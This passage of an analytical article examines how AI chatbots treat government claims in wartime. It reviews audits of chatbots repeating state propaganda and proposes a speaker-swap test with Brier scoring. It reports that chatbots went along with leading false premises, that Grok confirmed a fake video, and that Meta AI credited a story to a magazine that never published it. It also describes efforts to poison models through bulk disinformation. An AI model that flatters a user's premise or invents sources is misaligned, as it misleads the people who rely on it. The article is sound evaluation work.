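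The mistaken identification doesn't prove that the first claim is false, since a press office could misread a blurry video and still be right about its own forces' launches. But CENTCOM said it had reached its conclusion after looking into the reports. If that inquiry got the video wrong, its claim about launches, which outsiders can't check, deserves less trust. On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces also carried out this strike and that it, too, was a war crime. The mission may have relied partly on the same video, so its finding may not be fully independent confirmation.

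The case against the United States is therefore strong, but weaker than for Minab. No leaked military inquiry supports it, and the official denial still stands. Because this was apparently the missile's first use in combat, experts also had little earlier footage to compare. A model should reflect that difference:

An American missile very likely hit the sports hall in Lamerd on 28 February 2026, killing 21 people. Weapons experts consulted by several news organisations identified it from video as a US Precision Strike Missile, and a UN mission found reasonable grounds to hold American forces responsible. US Central Command denies launching anything within 30 miles of the city that day and says the missile looks like an Iranian Hoveyzeh, but specialists say the video doesn't match that weapon. American launch records or identifiable missile fragments could establish whose missile it was.

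### A real photograph and a fake one

In early March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of excavators digging rows of graves in Minab. The photograph was authentic, but Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok both placed it somewhere else and connected it with other disasters. Fact-checkers later confirmed that it showed the cemetery in Minab. The models' mistake gave people a reason to think that Iran had invented the funerals.

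Araghchi had an obvious interest in the picture's effect, which is a good reason to check it but not enough reason to reject it. Rows of fresh graves look much the same in any country, so a resemblance to an older photograph is weak evidence of where this one was taken. A model could have looked for pictures of the same ground from another angle. The AP distributed a picture of the graves dated 2 March, which, according to its caption, the Iranian government's foreign media department had released. If a model can't match the place, it should say that it doesn't know. Even a confirmed location would show only that people were digging many graves in Minab, not who had fired the missile.

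The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper close to the Iranian government, published an image of damage to a military base that turned out to be AI-generated. Mehr is also close to the government, so a system that judged images and videos only by who controls the outlet would have treated Mehr's genuine Tomahawk video and the newspaper's fake the same way. Bellingcat's checks distinguish them because it is hard to invent a picture of a base that matches real satellite images, down to the position of the walls and the angle of the shadows. A system that finds a fake has reason to examine the newspaper's next picture more closely, but not to reject Mehr's video.

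## Testing deployed systems for misplaced trust

Gemini and Grok both gave the wrong location for a genuine photograph of the graves in Minab, but one mistake doesn't show whether a chatbot generally trusts a government too much or too little. Researchers test that with audits, asking a chatbot a fixed set of questions and scoring every answer. Headline figures from audits published since 2025 range from 5% to 57%, mostly because the audits counted different things.

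### What the audits found

Two audits counted the sources that chatbots cite. In *Talking points*, an audit for the London think tank ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages and looked for Russian state sources in the 300 responses. For FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in autumn 2025. They ended every question with "Cite your sources" and counted links to what FDD calls state-aligned media.

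Audits have tested whether chatbots go along with false claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions based on pro-Kremlin claims. They repeated each question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, for 416 responses in total. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, as described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report a separate NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, in English and Mandarin.

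The fourth came from Demos, a British think tank. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded, and collected 3,000 responses from five models.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) is the only one of these studies that examined what a chatbot told real users. It covers about 130,000 of Grok's posts on X from the first days of the June 2025 war.

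| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas | Answers citing a Russian state source, open or covert | 18% |
| FDD | Answers citing "state-aligned" media | 57% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Answers supporting a false pro-Kremlin claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Answers citing the Pravda network | 8% |
| NPR | Answers that failed to reject a false narrative clearly | About 25% |
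| Lin and Blachez | Answers repeating a false pro-China claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| Miller and colleagues | Answers treating the fake group's claims as legitimate or true | 16.6% |
| DFRLab | Grok's replies confirming that a fake video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, before X displayed a correction | 31% |

Grok replied 312 times to users who asked about the airport video, and sometimes contradicted itself within a minute. It also told one user that Daily Iran Military, an X account that describes itself as commentary, was the official account of Iran's military, and told another that it wasn't. A system that makes this mistake can't reliably identify official statements, so it can't weigh them properly. Grok was more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it couldn't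 verify the story.

### Why the figures differ

An AI system can cite a source without endorsing it. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 responses that linked to the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Russian material in bulk. Only four used the links to support a false claim. About ten others presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

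FDD counted every link to state-aligned media, regardless of how the answer used it. Its list of such media includes the Kremlin's website, and one of its questions asked for Russia's stated justifications for the invasion. The Kremlin's own text is the best evidence of what Russia said, but FDD would have counted an answer that linked to it towards the 57% figure.

FDD worries that readers who click a link to check an answer will find a source more slanted than the answer. In its example, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza but linked to an Al Jazeera headline with the figure 70%. The headline was about "no-go zones", so the two numbers may measure different things. The worry is more justified when readers can't tell from the link where the text came from. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an RT article alongside reputable sources in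 answers to questions in three languages.

The definition of propaganda probably matters even more. FDD's list includes Al Jazeera, Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* and Singapore's Channel News Asia as well as RT's sister outlet Sputnik. FDD says chatbots sent users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time. If that figure and the 57% cover the same set of answers, only about 5% of answers cited a listed outlet but not Al Jazeera. A reader who thinks Al Jazeera's editors are independent would draw a very different conclusion from the same data.

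Leading questions also raise the figures. In the ISD audit, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to questions with a pro-Russian slant, and 24% of responses to requests for material to support a pro-Russian view. Half of the questions in the NPR test, and half of those behind NewsGuard's 24% and 33% figures, were worded as if the false claim were true.

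Leading questions are a fair test, since people do ask things like "Why did the US bomb Lamerd?" But they partly measure how readily a chatbot agrees with its user, so audits should report results for neutral and leading questions separately. Google objected to the test queries, telling NPR they were "rare". The AI companies could settle this by publishing figures on what people ask, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that they had not shared data even on how often people use chatbots for current events.

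The choice of claims also has a large effect on test results. The chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims about Taiwan in 35% of answers and false claims about the West in 20%. Demos chose claims that hardly anyone outside the fake group had made, such as that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Few users will ask about such claims, but a chatbot that takes them seriously has a problem.

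Results for one version of a model may not apply to another, or even to the same model in a different product. When FDD repeated its neutral Gaza questions through developer interfaces, the models cited the Turkish agency Anadolu twice, compared with 14 times in the chat apps. The Demos audit included GPT-4.1 Mini. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports OpenAI's statement that it offered the model only to developers and has since retired it. Lin and Blachez list Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both several generations old by 2026, among the systems they tested that year.

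Scoring rules differ as well. To pass NPR's test, an answer had to challenge the false claim at the start, analyse it correctly and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, because it credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph. Under a looser rule, it might have received some credit for expressing doubt.

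NPR's result and NewsGuard's English result are both about a quarter. This agreement is weak confirmation, because NewsGuard supplied the false claims for both tests. It also supplied the fact-checks NPR used for scoring.

### Deliberate flooding or missing coverage

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text meant to end up in their training data or search results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids (topics with little reliable coverage) explain the errors better. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it.

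The study's best evidence against successful grooming is that all 34 links to the Pravda network appeared in responses to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None of the 96 responses to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained a link to the network. Successful grooming should have affected responses to both kinds of question. The ISD audit also found only two links to the network in 300 responses.

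FDD's results fit the data-void explanation less well. Pravda and TASS appeared in citations for 20% of its neutral questions about Ukraine, and Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, which news outlets worldwide cover. FDD attributes this to newspapers blocking AI crawlers or charging for access, while state media don't. If that is right, a chatbot can face a data void even on a topic that journalists have covered thoroughly.

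Demos argues that the fake rights group targets AI systems on purpose. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, says that 98% of the group's pages in the audit gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, an intemperate blog post, makes the good objection that a common WordPress plugin sets that permission by default, and that the same setting appears on Demos's own page about the report. If so, the setting is almost no evidence of intent, because the group's pages would have it whether or not the group was targeting AI.

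The blog also objects that Demos never checked whether the claims came from search or from training data. The answers contained 437 different links, which suggests that search supplied at least some of the material.

The two explanations are compatible, since flooding works best where few other sources exist. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

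Whether the false claim entered through training or through search matters more to a developer than the group's intent, because the remedies differ. To find out, the developer could ask each question with search off, then again with search on after reliable coverage appears. An error that came only from search should mostly disappear the second time.

DFRLab's data approximate the second half of that test. X eventually attached a Community Note, a correction written by users, to the fake airport video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still called the footage real. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly and cited fact-checkers.

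Most of the audits take their false claims largely from fact-checkers' files, so they may partly measure whether a chatbot can find a fact-check. A chatbot has to weigh the sources itself on the first day of an event, when no fact-check exists.

### The auditors' own interests

Auditors have interests too, so readers should weigh their results as they would a ministry's claims.

- NewsGuard sells AI companies data for avoiding false claims, so it gains when chatbots look unreliable. That makes the fairly good result of its test with NPR more believable.
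- FDD campaigns for a hard line against Iran and has long criticised Qatar, which funds Al Jazeera. Its method gives Al Jazeera a large share of the blame.
- Demos recommends that the British government do more to protect AI systems from manipulation. The flyingpenguin post says that Will Perrin, who helped design Britain's online safety law, funded the report.
- The European Media and Information Fund, which Google helped to start with a pledge of €25 million, supported the ISD audit. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources, but it didn't always link to its sources at all, which would lower its count.
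- DFRLab belongs to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that takes money from the US and allied governments.
- ASL19 runs Factnameh, the Persian-language fact-checker whose mentions by Grok it was studying.

Alyukov and colleagues report no funding for their audit. They have a position to defend, since they argue that alarm about disinformation can do harm. But they published their questions and data, so others can repeat the audit.

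### Which governments the audits leave out

Every claim in the four false-claim audits was false and favoured Russia, China or Iran. A badly designed model could therefore do very well on them, either by believing whatever the US, Ukrainian and Taiwanese governments said or by rejecting every claim it was asked about.

Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six correctly rejected the premise. But a chatbot that relied only on the Ukrainian government's account would have given the same answer, so the question can't show whether the chatbots weighed the evidence or sided with Ukraine.

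The citation audits have the same gap. FDD's list includes Chinese embassies and the Russian foreign ministry but no official source from the United States, Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan. The US Congress's website was the second most cited source in FDD's data, after Wikipedia, and FDD didn't treat that as a problem. It usually isn't, but the site can also carry a government's untested claims about a war.

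No published audit appears to measure how often chatbots accept false claims from the American, Israeli, Ukrainian or Indian government. Some studies address related questions. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour governments over other sources, but they used invented agencies and peacetime facts. *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict* gives Gemini and ChatGPT pairs of prompts about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, one that names the parties and one that doesn't, but it tests for discrimination against Arabs. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims it was checking, including claims about the American and Israeli war with Iran. It found several errors, such as models attributing footage from elsewhere to Iran or Israel.

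Nobody can yet say whether chatbots trust these governments too much. This gap in the evidence probably reflects who pays for audits and which collections of false claims already exist, and it doesn't show that the problem is small.

### What happens when researchers change the speaker

The most direct way to detect favouritism is to change only who a statement is attributed to. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 4,800 short opinion statements on 24 topics, including Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. Four models wrote the statements, and the same four rated their agreement with each one from 0 to 100%. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with an author such as "a person from China", "a person from the USA" or another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

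When no author was named, the four models mostly agreed with the statements and with one another. All four agreed less when a statement was attributed to a Chinese person. The drop was largest for the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement on international politics fell by about 24 points. Agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

On Gaza, DeepSeek showed a tiny effect in the opposite direction, favouring Chinese authors over American ones. A test on a single war could therefore miss a bias or wrongly suggest that it applies everywhere.

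The models' explanations suggest that they marked statements down for not fitting the speaker, not simply out of hostility to China. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese person to follow Beijing's position. Grok 2's rating of a defence of public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

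If the habit carries over from opinions to facts, a model would discount official admissions when it should give them extra weight. Germani and Spitale didn't test this, and the sources in their study were private individuals rather than governments. The four models they tested are also old by now.

### What happens when researchers change the language

A user's language can have a similar effect. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets. The estimates were 27% lower on average (±11 percentage points) in the attacker's language. For 50 randomly chosen strikes in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the estimates were 34% higher in Arabic than in Hebrew,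 according to the University of Zurich.

The number of people who died doesn't depend on the language of the question, so at least one set of answers must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, because Arabic sources may exaggerate deaths, Hebrew sources may omit them, or both.

GPT-3.5 answered from memory. A chatbot with search could avoid the problem by reading sources in both languages, or make it worse by reading only those in the user's language. NewsGuard's test suggests that the second often happens. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it said they had and cited China's state news agency, Xinhua.

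The overall gap in that test, 33% against 24%, is less reliable than it looks because each claim accounts for 10% of the answers in each language (22 of 220). A single claim that every chatbot got right in English and wrong in Mandarin would produce the whole nine-point difference. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English.

The ISD audit found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. This is consistent with the other results, since none of these languages is the main language of Russia or Ukraine. A language test is most likely to find differences when it uses the languages of the countries at war.

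### Designing the missing test

A test of misplaced trust needs claims from many governments, including those of the countries where the big AI companies are based. It could work in six steps:

1. Collect official claims of the same kind from each government, such as first-day accounts of a disputed strike.
2. Keep only the claims that later evidence has settled, and choose equal numbers of true and false ones for each government.
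3. Ask chatbots neutral questions about them, using only sources that were public on a given date.
4. Change the speaker, keeping the claim and the evidence the same.
5. Ask again in the languages of both sides and in a third language.
6. Have graders who don't know the speaker mark each answer as accepting the claim, rejecting it or leaving it open.

False claims for the first step are easy to find for governments that the audits left out.

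| Speaker | First official account | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| United States, August 2021 | A drone strike in Kabul removed an imminent Islamic State threat | The Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians |
| Israel, May 2022 | Palestinian gunmen had probably shot the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh | The Israeli army found a "high possibility" that one of its soldiers had shot her by accident |
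| Ukraine, November 2022 | The missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów wasn't Ukrainian | Polish and NATO officials judged it to be a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile |

True official claims matter as much as false ones in these tests. In April 2022 Ukraine said its missiles had hit the Russian cruiser Moskva, while Russia blamed a fire on board. American officials soon confirmed the Ukrainian account.

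The test would have to leave out some claims that are still disputed. India still says it shot down a Pakistani F-16 in 2019, but *Foreign Policy* reported that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. The count has never been published in full. Reviewers from several countries should decide which claims are settled, because otherwise the test would reflect one government's view.

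Both sides in a war constantly make claims about enemy losses, so testers can pair one side's claims with the other's. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* combines reports on the war in Ukraine in a statistical model and finds that both sides probably overstate the other's losses of personnel, and that Russian sources understate Russia's own. A chatbot that discounted Moscow's figures for Ukrainian dead but repeated Kyiv's figures for Russian dead as fact would therefore show favouritism.

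Changing the speaker won't work with famous events, because a model will have learned in training who was involved. Researchers could instead write realistic invented cases and supply all the documents. The claim must be one that either government might plausibly make, or the test will produce odd results like those Germani and Spitale got when they attributed support for Taiwanese independence to a Chinese person.

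A model may have a good reason to treat two governments differently, because one admits its mistakes more often. The test documents should therefore give both governments the same record of past accuracy. If the model still treats them very differently, the difference is hard to justify.

A test about events in 2022 can overstate a chatbot's judgment if the chatbot finds an article from 2023. Full Fact partly solves this problem by questioning chatbots just before it publishes a fact-check. An auditor could go further by questioning chatbots daily during a new war, saving each answer with the pages it drew on, and scoring the answers when the evidence becomes available. Those records would also show how quickly a chatbot stops relying on a discredited official account.

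### Scoring the test

Suppose a chatbot accepts 16 of 20 claims from government A (80%) and 6 of 20 matched claims from government B (30%). With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for the 50-point gap runs from about 23 to 77 points. The chatbot almost certainly favours A, but the size of the bias is uncertain.

The gap alone doesn't show which kind of error the chatbot is making. Suppose that 10 of each government's 20 claims were true, and that the full results were these:

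| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims accepted | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| False claims accepted | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| True claims rejected | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct answers overall | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The chatbot trusts A too readily and distrusts B automatically. Accuracy scores would hide this, because 70% for A and 80% for B look similar, and would even suggest that the chatbot treats B better. An audit that used only false claims would catch the error about A but give the chatbot a perfect score on B.

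A calibration score checks whether a chatbot is as confident as it should be. The usual one is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of claims, p is the probability the chatbot assigns to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. A perfect score is 0, and a chatbot that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the chatbot in the example gives 90% to every claim it accepts and 10% to every claim it rejects, it scores 0.25 on government A's claims and 0.17 on government B's. Its score on A's claims is no better than that of a chatbot that gives every claim 50%. The auditor has to ask for these probabilities separately, because most answers will express confidence only in words.

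The Brier score also penalizes hedging on everything. A chatbot that answered 50% to every claim would show no gap between governments and accept no false claims, but its Brier score would stay at 0.25 however good the evidence was.

The check for reflexive distrust should also test for omissions, because a chatbot can ignore a true official claim without rejecting it. The auditor could ask an open question, such as what is happening in a certain town, and include an accurate evacuation order among the documents. An answer that omits the order fails, even if everything in it is true. The auditor should repeat the question with an order from each government.

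Attributing the same 20 claims to each speaker in turn gives a stronger result than comparing two separate sets. Suppose the chatbot accepts five claims from both speakers, 11 only from A, one only from B, and three from neither. The totals are again 16 for A and 6 for B. If the speaker made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would happen by chance only about six times in a thousand.

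An auditor would need about 190 claims per government to measure the gap between two separate sets of claims to within 10 points. Asking about the same claim again doesn't help much, because the answers will mostly contain the same error. But some repetition is useful, since in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's answers differed between sessions in 17% of cases on average. The auditor could ask each question several times, average the answers, and count the result as one claim.
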